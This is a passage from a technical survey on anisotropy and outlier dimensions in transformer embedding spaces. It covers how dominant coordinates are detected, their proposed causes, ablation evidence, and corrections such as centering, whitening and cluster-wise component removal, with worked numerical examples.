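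It is safest to run the procedure twice, once with the first position and the special tokens and once without them. If a coordinate dominates the cosine only in the first run, comparisons between ordinary tokens do not need correcting for it.

### Dominant directions that combine many coordinates

The procedure examines one coordinate at a time, so it can miss a dominant direction that is spread across many of them. For example, rotating the eight-vector sample so that its long axis points along (1, 1, 1) leaves every cosine unchanged. Each coordinate now has a third of the variance, and if any one is deleted, the other two still dominate in the same way. But the leading principal component still has 99.8% of the variance.

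Multilingual BERT (mBERT) is close to this case in its final layer. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) averaged 10,000 random vectors and looked for coordinates of the resulting vector that were more than three standard deviations from their mean. It found an obvious outlier in English BERT but no major one in mBERT, even though the mBERT space was highly anisotropic.

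Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, did find outliers in mBERT. They used a different version of the model and averaged the vectors over each sentence, which makes the rule more sensitive. Their cosine contributions partly reconcile the two results:

- In the final layer, seven coordinates passed the three-standard-deviation rule, but together they supplied only about 0.10 of a mean cosine of 0.61.
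- In layer 8, two coordinates supplied 0.55 of a mean cosine of 0.73.

The same model can therefore have rogue dimensions in the middle and a cone without any at the output.

The same decomposition can find directions that don't line up with a single coordinate if it uses principal components instead of coordinates. For any complete set of perpendicular unit vectors eᵢ, the cosine of u and v is the sum of (u · eᵢ)(v · eᵢ) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖). Step 5 then removes the vectors' components along the chosen directions. Principal components are computed from centered vectors, so the direction of the mean needs a separate check.

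The participation ratio quickly indicates whether this extra work is worthwhile, because the leading component's share of the variance is always at least 1 divided by that ratio. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* reports a participation ratio of about 53 for mBERT's averaged sentence vectors. Their leading component therefore has at least 1.9% of the variance, nearly four times the largest coordinate's 0.5%.

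### How large is large enough

Researchers use "rogue" and "outlier" for different sets of coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel set no fixed cutoff. Others do, but they apply it to different quantities.

*BERT Busters* (2021) looks for outliers in the model's weights rather than its vectors. LayerNorm, which rescales each vector, multiplies every coordinate by a learned scaling factor and adds a learned bias. The paper calls a coordinate an outlier if both its scaling factor and its bias are at least three standard deviations from the layer's mean in at least half of the layers. It lowered the requirement to a third of the layers for BERT-large and to two standard deviations for RoBERTa. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) also requires that disabling the coordinate do at least five times as much damage to accuracy on a language task.

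Two newer definitions select coordinates by the size of their values in the vectors. In *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) rank the absolute values of all coordinates over 50,000 text fragments and select each coordinate that is in the top 1% for at least half of the fragments. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the vectors of each vocabulary entry, then selects coordinates whose root-mean-square value over these averages exceeds 15 times the layer's median.

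| Source | Quantity | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| *BERT Busters* | LayerNorm weights | 3 standard deviations, in half of the layers |
| Hämmerl and colleagues | Mean of each coordinate | 3 standard deviations, with a stricter check at 5 |
| *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics* | Largest coordinate's share of the variance | 0.01 |
| Macocco and colleagues | Absolute value on each input | Top 1%, for half of the inputs |
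| *Attention Mean Fields* | Root-mean-square of vocabulary averages | 15 times the median, in any layer |

The rules differ most on coordinates that are extreme on only a few tokens. Such a coordinate can easily exceed the variance cutoff, but it cannot meet the definition of Macocco and colleagues, who separate their outlier dimensions from massive activations for this reason. They also record only the vector after about 100 words of context, so their sample never includes the first position.

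Rules based on standard deviations will usually flag some dimensions. If the means of 768 coordinates followed a normal distribution, about two would lie more than three standard deviations out by chance, compared with an expected 0.0004 at five. This probably explains why Hämmerl and colleagues still found "outliers" after whitening. These outliers were tiny and could change when the calculation was repeated, so Hämmerl and colleagues do not count them as real.

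The cutoff of 0.01 for the variance share has a different weakness, which is that it doesn't adjust for the width of the layer. BERT's largest coordinate counts as dominant with 1.5% of the variance, about 12 times an equal share among 768 coordinates. The largest coordinate of SFR-Embedding-Mistral doesn't count as dominant with 0.5%, even though that is about 20 times an equal share among 4,096 coordinates.

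These definitions help identify candidate coordinates, but none of them measures the effect on the cosine. The removal test is still needed to show whether those coordinates change the comparisons.

### Later models and speech

A few coordinates can dominate the cosine in multilingual encoders as much as in the models from 2018 and 2019. Hämmerl and colleagues found that coordinate 588 contributed 0.77 of a mean cosine of 0.92 in layer 8 of XLM-R. The same coordinate still contributed 0.22 of a mean cosine of 0.35 in a sentence-embedding model derived from XLM-R.

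Newer decoders, models that generate text one token at a time, also have extreme coordinates. Macocco and colleagues found between 4 (OPT-13B) and 38 (Qwen-14B) in the last layer of each of eight such models. Most of these coordinates were not outliers in earlier layers of these models, so a list made for one layer may not apply to another. *Attention Mean Fields* selected 14 of 4,096 coordinates in Llama-3.1-8B and 53 of 5,120 in Qwen-3-14B. It selected 10 in GPT-2, where three account for most of the mean cosine in the last two layers.

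The extreme values vary widely in size between decoders. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) measured values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but no more than 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B and OLMo-1124-7B. Where the large values occurred in middle layers, one or two principal components explained 50% to 90% of the variance, while the models without them needed hundreds. This is hard to reconcile with the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, in which one component explains 91% of the variance even with the first position excluded. The most likely explanation seems to be that the studies sampled different tokens.

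These counts show that extreme coordinates are still common, but they don't measure how much each coordinate contributes to the cosine. The variance shares in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics* suggest that a single coordinate often dominates less than in GPT-2. The largest coordinate accounts for 41% of the variance in GPT-2, 15% in Qwen2.5-7B and 3% in Mistral-7B. In multilingual-E5-large, an embedding model with a mean cosine of 0.71, it accounts for only 0.2%.

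The evidence from speech is weaker. In *Assessing the Impact of Anisotropy in Neural Representations of Speech*, Rosina Fernandez, Guillaume and Wisniewski (2025) examined XLSR-53, a version of the speech model wav2vec2, on 1,000 Spanish recordings. Their reported figures show that the largest coordinate mean is between 2 and 10 times the second largest in every layer after the input, for example 90 against 15 in layer 12 and 27,151 against 7,948 in layer 22, although they describe the gap as several orders of magnitude. The largest coordinates stand out because the typical coordinate mean is about 1 in most layers, but the researchers did not measure how much these coordinates contribute to the cosine.

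## Deciding whether the dominant dimensions are noise

A coordinate can dominate the cosine and still carry information that the model uses. Corrections shrink or delete such coordinates, so the first questions are where the large values come from and how the model behaves without them. Researchers have proposed several origins, and more than one can be right, because some explanations concern the vocabulary vectors and others the contextual embeddings inside the network.

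### Word frequency

Gao, He and colleagues (2019), in *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models*, start from the way a model chooses its next word. The model takes the dot product of its final vector h with an output vector w for each word in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns these scores into probabilities:

P(word l) = exp(h · w_l) / Σⱼ exp(h · w_j)

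Training raises the probability of the word that came next in the text. Each step moves that word's output vector towards the hidden state h and moves all the other output vectors away from it. A rare word is almost never the next word, so its vector moves away from nearly every h. In the translation data that Gao and colleagues used, more than 90% of words had a frequency below one in a thousand, so the vectors for most of the vocabulary move in much the same direction.

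Gao and colleagues prove this for a word that never occurs in the training text. If some direction has a negative dot product with every h, moving the word's vector along that direction keeps lowering the loss, so the vector's length grows without limit. Such a direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the h vectors, the smallest convex region that contains them all, does not contain the origin. The proof therefore assumes that the h vectors already lie to one side of the origin, which Gao and colleagues expect from layer normalization. They also prove that, under certain conditions, rare words behave in nearly the same way. In the Transformer they trained for translation, almost all pairs of word vectors had a positive cosine, while word2vec vectors spread out around the origin.

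This explains why output vectors form a cone. It also explains a cone among input vectors in models with weight tying, which use the same vectors for input and output. But it is probably not the main cause of the cone inside recent models, because vocabulary vectors are much less concentrated than contextual embeddings.

A shared mean among the output vectors has no effect on the model's predictions. Adding the same vector c to every output vector adds h · c to every score, and the softmax cancels it. Gao and colleagues also argue that the cone limits what the model can express, but the shared mean matters less here than they suggest, because only a lack of spread around that mean could limit the predictions.

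Inside BERT, the size of a token's values in the two outlier coordinates, 308 and 381, also correlates with the token's frequency in the training data. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) found a much higher correlation for these coordinates than for random ones, and leaving out the special tokens did not change the overall trend. The correlation peaked in the early layers for coordinate 308 and in the middle layers for 381.

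A correlation does not show that frequency causes the outliers, and evidence from other kinds of data is mixed. Puccetti and colleagues found no outliers in a protein model or an audio model, and suggest this may be because the models' vocabularies have only 30 to 40 tokens. But they did find outliers in a Vision Transformer, which processes image patches and has no word vocabulary.

### The optimizer

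The word-frequency explanation is incomplete because plain gradient descent leaves the mean of the output vectors unchanged. The gradient for w_l, the output vector of word l, is (p_l − y_l)h, where h is the hidden state, p_l is the word's predicted probability, and y_l is 1 for the correct word and 0 for the others. The p values and the y values each sum to 1, so the gradients sum to zero. The vectors of rare words still drift together, but the vectors of words that do occur move the opposite way.

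Adam, the optimizer used to train most language models, breaks this balance. It divides each gradient by the square root of a running average of past squared gradients, called the second moment, and keeps a separate average for every number in every word's vector. In a vocabulary of 1,000 words, the right word might have a predicted probability of 0.5 while the other 999 share the rest equally. Gradient descent then moves the right word's vector 0.5h towards h and each of the others about 0.0005h away, so the movements sum to zero. On its first step, Adam divides each gradient by its own size, so every movement is equally large. In a coordinate where h is positive, the right word's value rises by one unit and the other 999 values each fall by one unit, so the mean falls by 0.998 units.

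Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025), in *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, argue that Adam's second moment is a cause of anisotropic word vectors. Their variant of Adam replaces the separate scale for each word vector with an average over the vocabulary, so the vectors' movements cancel again. They report better word vectors, and better performance when the dataset is large enough. Because they changed the training itself, their result is stronger evidence than a correlation, but it concerns only the word vectors.

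*From Attention to Activation* (2024) applies a related idea to the vectors inside the network. Adam computes its averages in the model's coordinates, which can give a few coordinates unusually large updates. The paper's optimizer, OrthoAdam, applies an orthogonal transformation, such as a rotation, to the gradients before computing the averages. This nearly eliminated the outliers and greatly reduced the kurtosis of the hidden vectors, a measure of how extreme their largest values are. For a vector of 768 numbers, kurtosis is about 3 if the values follow a normal distribution and about 768 if only one value is nonzero.

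*S2D* (2026) draws on several such results to argue that the size of the outliers is mostly an artifact of the optimizer, although the directions they lie along carry meaning. There is good evidence that models can train well without rogue dimensions. But kurtosis depends on the choice of coordinates, and a dominant direction spread over hundreds of coordinates would not raise it. OrthoAdam may therefore remove the alignment with single coordinates and leave some of the anisotropy. Removing outliers from a model that was trained with them may also be harmful, even if other models train well without them, because the model's other weights have adapted to their presence.

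### Layer normalization and position

*BERT Busters* attributes the outliers in the BERT family to layer-normalization scaling factors and biases that are large in the same coordinate throughout the model. For each coordinate i, layer normalization outputs γᵢzᵢ + βᵢ, where zᵢ is the normalized value, γᵢ the scaling factor and βᵢ the bias. A large βᵢ gives the coordinate a large mean, and a large γᵢ magnifies its variation between tokens.

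This identifies the weights that produce the large values, but not why training made those weights large. The timing gives a weak clue. In a medium-sized BERT, outliers appeared around training step 50,000, about when the model's predictions began to improve, but Puccetti and colleagues point out that the learning-rate warm-up ended at the same time. In a full-sized BERT, they found that disabling the more important outlier hurt accuracy only after step 80,000.

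Position is another candidate cause. *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings*, a 2021 paper by Luo, Kulmizev and Mao, linked the outliers of BERT and RoBERTa to the learned vectors that these models add to mark each token's position. Luo and colleagues tested this directly by training RoBERTa without position vectors, and the outliers disappeared. This fits the special behavior of the first position in GPT-2 and RoBERTa. But position vectors can't be a necessary cause, because the Llama and Qwen models also have extreme coordinates, and they encode position by rotating vectors inside the attention calculation instead of adding position vectors.

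### Training gradients

*Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) offers a newer explanation, which treats the region that a word's vectors occupy as a small patch of a curved surface. Moving a vector a short distance t along the surface changes it by about t in the flat (tangent) directions but only about t² in the directions in which the surface bends. The gradient of a weight matrix is proportional to the input vector, so if t is 0.1, the bending directions receive updates roughly a tenth as large, and training mainly strengthens the flat directions. Later gradients then depend even more on the flat directions, and attention and residual connections (which add each layer's output to its input) can carry the imbalance through the network.

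The effect should be strongest for frequent words if their vectors stay closest to their centers. Bernas and colleagues checked whether they do by tracking each word's vector across training checkpoints. Distance from the center correlated with log frequency at about −0.5 in the Pythia and SmolLM2 models. In two sizes of EuroBERT the correlations were about −0.2 and 0.1, and the positive one is in the opposite direction from the prediction.

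They then used the high-variance directions of early activations in ten models as a proxy for the flat directions, and compared the gradient energy along them with the energy along an equal number of other directions. In the middle layer of EuroBERT-610M, the high-variance directions had 21.3 times as much gradient energy as the others early in training and 2.33 times as much late in training. They describe the effect as weaker late in training, but there are exceptions. At the input to ModernCamemBERT's first layer, the ratio rose from 225 to 419.

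High ratios in this test are weaker evidence than they appear. Each gradient is a sum of products between the input vectors and an error signal. Even if the error signal were unrelated to the input, directions with more input variance would receive more gradient energy, so ratios well above 1 are almost guaranteed when the comparison uses high-variance directions. The results are consistent with the theory, but they don't show that the gradients created the anisotropy. The claim that the geometry is fixed early in training also needs qualification. AIRI's *shape of learning*, a research institute's account of its own experiments, describes a local dimensionality that rises to no more than 60 early in pretraining and then declines almost steadily.

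### Self-attention and massive activations

Word frequency seems to be only part of the explanation for the cone, which also appears in models where a long-tailed vocabulary should not be a factor. In *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, Godey, Clergerie and Sagot (2024) found anisotropy in language models whose training objectives should avoid the frequency effect, and in Transformers trained on other kinds of data. They also examined untrained layers and traced part of the problem to attention itself.

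In attention, each token has a query vector q and a key vector k. The weight that token i gives to token j depends on qᵢ · kⱼ, and a softmax makes the weights for each query add up to 1. According to *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, queries and keys drift along a shared direction during training, which makes the dot products larger and allows sharper attention patterns. Splitting the vectors into means and remainders shows how. Write qᵢ = μ_q + sᵢ and kⱼ = μ_k + rⱼ. The terms that contain μ_k are the same for every j, so the softmax cancels them and leaves

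μ_q · rⱼ + sᵢ · rⱼ

The first term is the same for every query. If μ_q is long, all tokens attend mostly to the few tokens whose keys extend furthest along μ_q.

*Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) reports that the larger Pythia models have isotropic embedding spaces and attributes this to the weights of the final layer normalization. This counterexample shows that anisotropy is not strictly inherent to transformers, but attention may still tend to produce it, especially since a final normalization can hide a cone in the layers before it.

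Massive activations are an extreme case of a few tokens drawing most of the attention. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun et al., 2024) reports activations up to 100,000 times larger than typical ones, mostly at the first token and a few delimiters. Their values hardly changed with the input, and attention concentrated on the tokens that had them. Because attention weights sum to 1, attention to a token that always contributes nearly the same vector works much like adding a fixed bias.

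Sun and colleagues tested this by changing the massive activations in a running model. Setting a handful of them to zero made the model's predictions collapse, but setting the same values to their average over many inputs hardly changed performance. The model depended on the large average values, while the small differences between inputs had little effect.

*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* found in 2025 that in some models, suppressing massive activations does not cause a collapse, so "indispensable" is too strong a general description. If the argument in *S2D* also applies to these activations, a different training procedure could keep them much smaller.

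### What happens when a coordinate is removed

Timkey and van Schijndel asked whether the coordinates that dominate the cosine also dominate the model's predictions. They set one coordinate in one layer to zero and compared the new word probabilities P′ with the original P using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖P′) = Σ P(word) log [P(word) / P′(word)]

To measure a coordinate's influence, we can zero it and average the divergence between the model's original and new predictions over many inputs. The divergence is 0 when the predictions don't change. Timkey and van Schijndel measured this for all 768 coordinates in each of the last four layers of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the coordinates that dominate the cosine barely changed the predictions. Rogue dimensions often had more influence than ordinary ones, but far less than their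 share of the cosine would suggest. This mismatch was smaller in BERT.

The evidence that outliers matter comes mainly from BERT after fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). *BERT Busters* reported large drops in performance after disabling a few outliers, and Puccetti and colleagues replicated the result. The table gives some of their scores, averaged over five runs. The model judges whether one sentence follows from another in MNLI, whether a sentence is grammatical in CoLA, and how similar two sentences are in STS-B.

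| Coordinates disabled | MNLI | CoLA | STS-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5 | 56.9 | 89.0 |
| Two random ones | 84.5 | 56.4 | 88.9 |
| 308 | 81.4 | 47.3 | 56.9 |
| 381 | 73.2 | 33.8 | 78.1 |
| 308 and 381 | 58.4 | 15.9 | 35.7 |

Disabling both coordinates removes 48 parameters out of about 110 million. The damage varies a good deal between runs, with a standard deviation of 17.4 points on STS-B without coordinate 308.

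Much of the disagreement comes from differences between the experiments. Puccetti and colleagues disabled each coordinate in all 12 layers, so the damage could build up from layer to layer. Timkey and van Schijndel changed one late layer, after which the model does little further computation. The two groups also chose coordinates differently. Puccetti and colleagues count a coordinate as an outlier only if disabling it does unusual damage, so their outliers matter partly by definition. *BERT Busters* itself found that the effect of disabling outliers varied in ELECTRA, XLNet, BART and GPT-2.

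It also matters whether the outliers are removed before or after fine-tuning. According to Puccetti and colleagues, the earlier BERT experiments showed that a model can recover completely if they are removed before. A fine-tuned model depends on these coordinates because they were present when it learned the task, but it could have learned the task without them.

Setting a coordinate with a large mean to zero removes both its differences between tokens and a large constant that later layers have adapted to. Take a vector with one coordinate at 180 and 767 others with a standard deviation of 0.77, roughly the values in XLNet's last layer. Zeroing the large coordinate reduces the vector's length from 181 to 21. If a normalization step follows, the other coordinates become about 8.5 times as large as they would have been without the zeroing. Replacing the coordinate with its mean avoids this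 problem, and the experiment by Sun and colleagues shows how different the two results can be. We can't determine from zero ablations alone whether a coordinate carries information about the input.

The softmax also explains how a huge coordinate in the last layer can have so little influence. When the output vectors act directly on that layer, coordinate i adds xᵢw_{l,i} to the score of word l. If the weights w_{l,i} are nearly equal across words, the softmax cancels the contribution however large xᵢ is. If the weights differ and xᵢ is nearly constant, the coordinate gives each word a fixed advantage or disadvantage in every context. This is most useful when it reflects how common each word is.

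Macocco and colleagues found this use of last-layer outliers in recent decoders. The outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens, and the remaining coordinates counteract them when a rarer word fits the context. This seems to conflict with the results for BERT, which predicted frequent words *more* often after Puccetti and colleagues disabled its outliers. The likely reason is that disabling a coordinate in every layer damages the model's ability to process context, and a model with little usable context defaults to common words.

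*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, 2023) gives another reason to be careful about deleting dominant dimensions. After a model was fine-tuned on a task, one outlier coordinate could be enough to perform that task with few errors. Deleting the dominant coordinate from a fine-tuned model could therefore remove what the researcher wants to measure. The result doesn't show that the coordinate held this knowledge before fine-tuning, because fine-tuning can easily place a new decision in a coordinate that already has high variance.

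### Whether isotropy helps a model

A separate argument for corrections is that isotropic models perform better. Gao and colleagues tested this by adding the mean cosine between word vectors to the training loss, and they report improvements of 2.0 points in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, and about one point in translation quality. *A Contrastive Framework for Neural Text Generation* (2022) attributes the repetitive text that models can produce to anisotropic token representations. Its method improved the text, but it changed both the training objective and the way words are chosen, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from isotropy.

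The cosine penalty acts on the mean cosine, which responds to the shared mean, so it can leave the spectrum unchanged. Rudman and Eickhoff (2023), in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, confirmed this in BERT, ALBERT and DistilBERT. The penalty shifted the mean, mostly in one coordinate, but after training on a sentiment task the last layers still had IsoScores of only 0.004 to 0.007. With 768 coordinates, that is a participation ratio of about 4 to 6. Zhang, Gao and colleagues, in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, prove that the penalty can't guarantee that embeddings avoid the cone.

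Rudman and Eickhoff then added a penalty on the spectrum, λ(1 − IsoScore\*), to the fine-tuning loss. IsoScore\* is a version of IsoScore that works on small batches. A positive λ pushes the vectors towards isotropy, and a negative λ pushes them away from it. Across nine tasks, performance tended to fall as isotropy rose. Fine-tuning with a negative λ beat ordinary fine-tuning in 21 of 27 combinations of model and task.

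However, the gains are small, with a median of about 0.3 points and a maximum of 1.23, and they are often within the variation between runs. Rudman and Eickhoff also tuned additional settings for their own method, which gives it an advantage over the baseline. The overall trend as λ changes is more convincing, but it only covers fine-tuning, where, as they acknowledge, a model has few steps to reorganize an already anisotropic space. A model trained from the start to be isotropic could behave differently.

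Classification gives a theoretical reason to expect some anisotropy. *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* (Mickus, Grönroos and Attieh, 2024) argues that isotropy conflicts with cluster structure. For example, suppose a ten-dimensional space contains two round clusters centered at +10 and −10 on the first coordinate, each with a variance of 1 in every direction. The total variance is 101 along the first coordinate and 1 along each of the others, so the direction that separates the clusters is dominant. Typical distances are 4.5 within a cluster and 20.5 between clusters.

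If we rescale the first coordinate until all variances are equal, those distances become 4.2 and 4.7. The clusters are now barely visible in the distances, although a threshold at zero on the first coordinate still separates them almost perfectly. With many more clusters, the conflict can disappear because their centers can spread evenly over all directions. For round clusters, this requires at least one more cluster than there are coordinates, and most classification tasks have far fewer classes than that.

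Recent embedding models show a similar pattern. In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) gave models the same 10,000 Wikipedia texts with instructions for different tasks. The IsoScores below are for three of the models.

| Instruction | gte-Qwen2 | E5-mistral | Nomic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.156 |
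| Clustering | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.136 |
| Retrieval query | 0.078 | 0.076 | 0.211 |
| Sentence similarity | 0.078 | 0.044 | 0.213 |

For gte-Qwen2, which has 3,584 coordinates, the participation ratio is about 20 with a classification instruction and 280 with a retrieval one. When Tsukagoshi and Sasano kept only two of those coordinates, the model still averaged 76.34 on classification, higher than the 75.69 that E5-large reached with all 1,024 of its coordinates. As they removed coordinates, performance fell faster on retrieval and sentence similarity than on classification.

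These are correlations, since Tsukagoshi and Sasano did not change isotropy and then measure performance. But they make it unlikely that one level of isotropy is best for every task. Tsukagoshi and Sasano also cite a 2023 finding by Ait-Saada and Nadif that making embeddings more isotropic does not necessarily improve clustering. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models*, by Ding, Martinkus and colleagues, cites evidence that contextual embeddings are isotropic within local regions even when the whole space is not. If so, a model may already use its space well, and global isotropy would be a poor target for training.

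### Separating the model from the measurement

How much a dominant coordinate matters to the model is a separate question from how much it affects the measurement. In the clearest example, XLNet's last layer, zeroing the dominant coordinate barely affects the predictions, yet the cosines after deletion bear almost no relation to those before. Conversely, a model may collapse when a large constant is removed, even though that constant cancels from every Euclidean distance.

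Removing coordinate 308 from a copy of BERT's vectors before computing similarities does not change the running model, so the accuracy BERT loses when the coordinate is ablated is not a reason to keep it in the analysis. The coordinate may, however, encode the property being studied. BERT's outliers track word frequency, so deleting them could be right for comparing meanings but wrong for testing whether the model represents rare and common words differently. A researcher can first check how well the coordinate alone predicts the property under study, and how well the other coordinates predict it without that one.

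## Choosing and fitting a correction

Once a researcher knows which directions dominate a layer, and whether they carry the property under study, they can choose a correction. The corrections below differ in how much of the geometry they remove. Most need a mean, variances or covariances estimated from a reference sample, and a badly chosen sample can distort the results more than the dominant directions did.

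### What each correction removes

Let μ be the mean vector of the reference sample, σᵢ the standard deviation of coordinate i, and C the covariance matrix, which has the variances of the coordinates on its diagonal and their covariances everywhere else. The principal components are the unit vectors u₁, u₂ and so on, with variances λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …

- Centering replaces x with x − μ.
- Standardization replaces each coordinate with (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.
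- Deleting named coordinates sets xᵢ to 0 for every i on a list.
- Top-component removal, the "all-but-the-top" method of Mu and Viswanath, centers x and then subtracts its components along the first D principal components. With y = x − μ, the result is y − (y · u₁)u₁ − … − (y · u_D)u_D.
- Whitening replaces x with W(x − μ), where W is a matrix that satisfies WᵀW = C⁻¹.
- Cluster-wise component removal sorts the vectors into clusters, then applies top-component removal to each cluster with that cluster's own mean and components.
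- Ranking replaces each coordinate with its rank among the coordinates of the same vector. The Pearson correlation between two lists of ranks is Spearman's ρ, which takes the place of the cosine.

| Correction | Shared mean | Unequal coordinate variances | Correlation between coordinates | Changes to the original vectors that don't affect the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centering | Removes | Leaves | Leaves | Adding a constant vector |
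| Standardization | Removes | Removes | Leaves | Adding a constant vector, rescaling any coordinate |
| Deleting coordinates | Removes in those coordinates | Removes in those coordinates | Leaves among the rest | Any change to the deleted coordinates |
| Top-component removal | Removes | Removes the top components' part | Removes the top components' part, can add more | Adding a constant vector, rotation |
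| Whitening | Removes | Removes | Removes | Adding a constant vector, any invertible linear map |
| Cluster-wise removal | Removes, with the differences between cluster means | Removes the top components' part in each cluster | As for top-component removal, in each cluster | Adding a constant vector, rotation |
| Ranking | Mostly leaves | Limits the effect | Leaves | Any increasing function applied to all coordinates of a vector |

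Centering is the mildest correction because it preserves every offset and every Euclidean distance, but it can't help with a coordinate with a large variance. After subtracting the mean, Timkey and van Schijndel found that one to three coordinates still drove the differences between cosines in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet.

Standardization corrects a rogue dimension without discarding it, by giving every coordinate the same variance. But this also amplifies a nearly constant coordinate, even if its small fluctuations are only rounding errors. Standardization also leaves correlations in place, and weak ones can add up. If 768 standardized coordinates all have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, the leading component has a variance of 1 + 767 × 0.1 = 77.7, which is 10% of the total. The participation ratio is then about 89 instead of 768. In the rotated eight-vector sample from earlier,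 where the long axis points along (1, 1, 1), the coordinate variances are already equal, so standardization doesn't change any cosines.

Ranking the coordinates within each vector needs no reference sample. The largest value gets the top rank whether it is 5 or 5,000, so a rogue dimension can't dominate. If the same coordinate ranks highest in two vectors of 768 coordinates, it contributes about 0.004 to their Spearman correlation. However, ranking does little about a cone whose mean involves many coordinates. Suppose the entries of the mean vector are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3, and each token adds independent normal deviations with a standard deviation of 1. Two unrelated tokens then have a Spearman correlation of about 0.89, because their coordinates fall in nearly the same order. Centering before ranking avoids this but requires a reference sample.

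Whitening is the strongest correction. After whitening, the dot product of two vectors x and y is (x − μ)ᵀC⁻¹(y − μ). If we multiply every original vector by an invertible matrix A, the covariance matrix C becomes ACAᵀ, and A cancels out of this formula. Whitening therefore discards everything about a layer that such a matrix can change, including which directions had more variance.

Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023) showed this invariance in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*. They matched English word vectors with their translations in five languages, then repeated the test after randomly rotating and rescaling each language's space. The accuracy of a method that can only rotate one space onto another fell from 78.41% to 20.19% on one set of vectors. Independent component analysis (ICA), which whitens the vectors and then rotates them, scored 43.27% before and 43.31%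 after.

Even whitening equalizes only the mean and covariance, so a whitened space has the same variance in every direction, but the shape of its distribution can still differ between directions. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that whitened word vectors have a "spiky" distribution, with long tails along particular axes. ICA uses this remaining structure to choose its rotation.

### A worked example of correlation

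Suppose a centered reference sample has two coordinates with the covariance matrix

C = [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]

and we want to compare a = (1, 0) with b = (0, 1). Both standard deviations are 1, so standardization changes nothing and the cosine stays at 0.

The principal components are (1, 1)/√2, with variance 1.9, and (1, −1)/√2, with variance 0.1. Whitening divides each component by its standard deviation. This shrinks the strong direction to 1/√1.9 = 0.73 of its length and stretches the weak one by a factor of 1/√0.1 = 3.2. Measured along the two components, a changes from (0.71, 0.71) to (0.51, 2.24) and b from (0.71, −0.71) to (0.51, −2.24). The new cosine is

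(0.26 − 5.00) / (0.26 + 5.00) = −0.9

Two perpendicular vectors now point in nearly opposite directions. Removing the top component makes them exactly opposite, with a cosine of −1, because only the weak direction is left.

We can't tell from the covariance matrix alone whether 0 or −0.9 is the better description. That takes outside evidence, such as human similarity ratings or known labels. If the two coordinates are noisy versions of the same property, the weak direction contains mostly noise, and whitening has made that noise the largest part of the comparison. If the difference between the coordinates represents a real but uncommon distinction, whitening makes it visible.

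### PCA and ZCA whitening

The condition WᵀW = C⁻¹ does not determine W. Kessy, Lewin and Strimmer (2015), in *Optimal Whitening and Decorrelation*, show that every solution has the form QC^(−1/2), where Q is an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection. The two most common choices are

PCA whitening: W = Λ^(−1/2)Uᵀ

ZCA whitening: W = UΛ^(−1/2)Uᵀ = C^(−1/2)

where U has the principal components as its columns and Λ has their variances on its diagonal. PCA whitening expresses each vector in terms of the principal components and rescales it. ZCA whitening does the same and then rotates the vector back to the original coordinates.

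PCA and ZCA whitening differ only by a rotation, which preserves dot products, so they give identical cosines. In the example, ZCA whitening turns a into (1.94, −1.22) and b into (−1.22, 1.94), and the cosine is again −0.9. The choice matters only when a researcher drops coordinates afterwards. Keeping just the first coordinate leaves 0.51 for both vectors after PCA whitening, with a cosine of 1, but 1.94 and −1.22 after ZCA whitening, with a cosine of −1.

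Kessy and colleagues prove that ZCA whitening keeps the vectors as close as possible to the originals in average squared distance. *Isotropy Matters* (2024), a paper on code search, regards ZCA as the most appropriate method for embedding spaces because it preserves the highest correlation with the original data. This is a good reason to use ZCA when individual coordinates have to keep their identity, but choosing it over another whitening method makes no difference to a cosine computed over all dimensions.

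The rotation does matter for interpreting individual axes. Yamagiwa and colleagues took the top five words on each axis and measured how clearly an unrelated word stood out from them. The average score was 1.04 for ZCA, 1.13 for PCA and 1.57 for ICA, although the whitened vectors from the three methods differ only by a rotation.

### Removing components cluster by cluster

*A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) argues that one set of dominant directions may not suit the whole space, because contextual embeddings form clusters with different dominant directions. The proposed method has three steps.

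1. Group the vectors with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each vector to the nearest of k cluster centers.
2. Subtract each cluster's mean from its members.
3. Compute each cluster's principal components and remove the first few.

The second step alone had a large effect on the partition score, which is 1 for a perfectly even space. Centering the whole space raised the score from 0.00005 to 0.010 in BERT and from 0.000003 to 0.015 in RoBERTa. Centering 20 clusters separately raised it to 0.262 in BERT and 0.603 in RoBERTa. GPT-2's score stayed close to zero, but the score also depends on vector length, so it may exaggerate the difference between GPT-2 and the other models.

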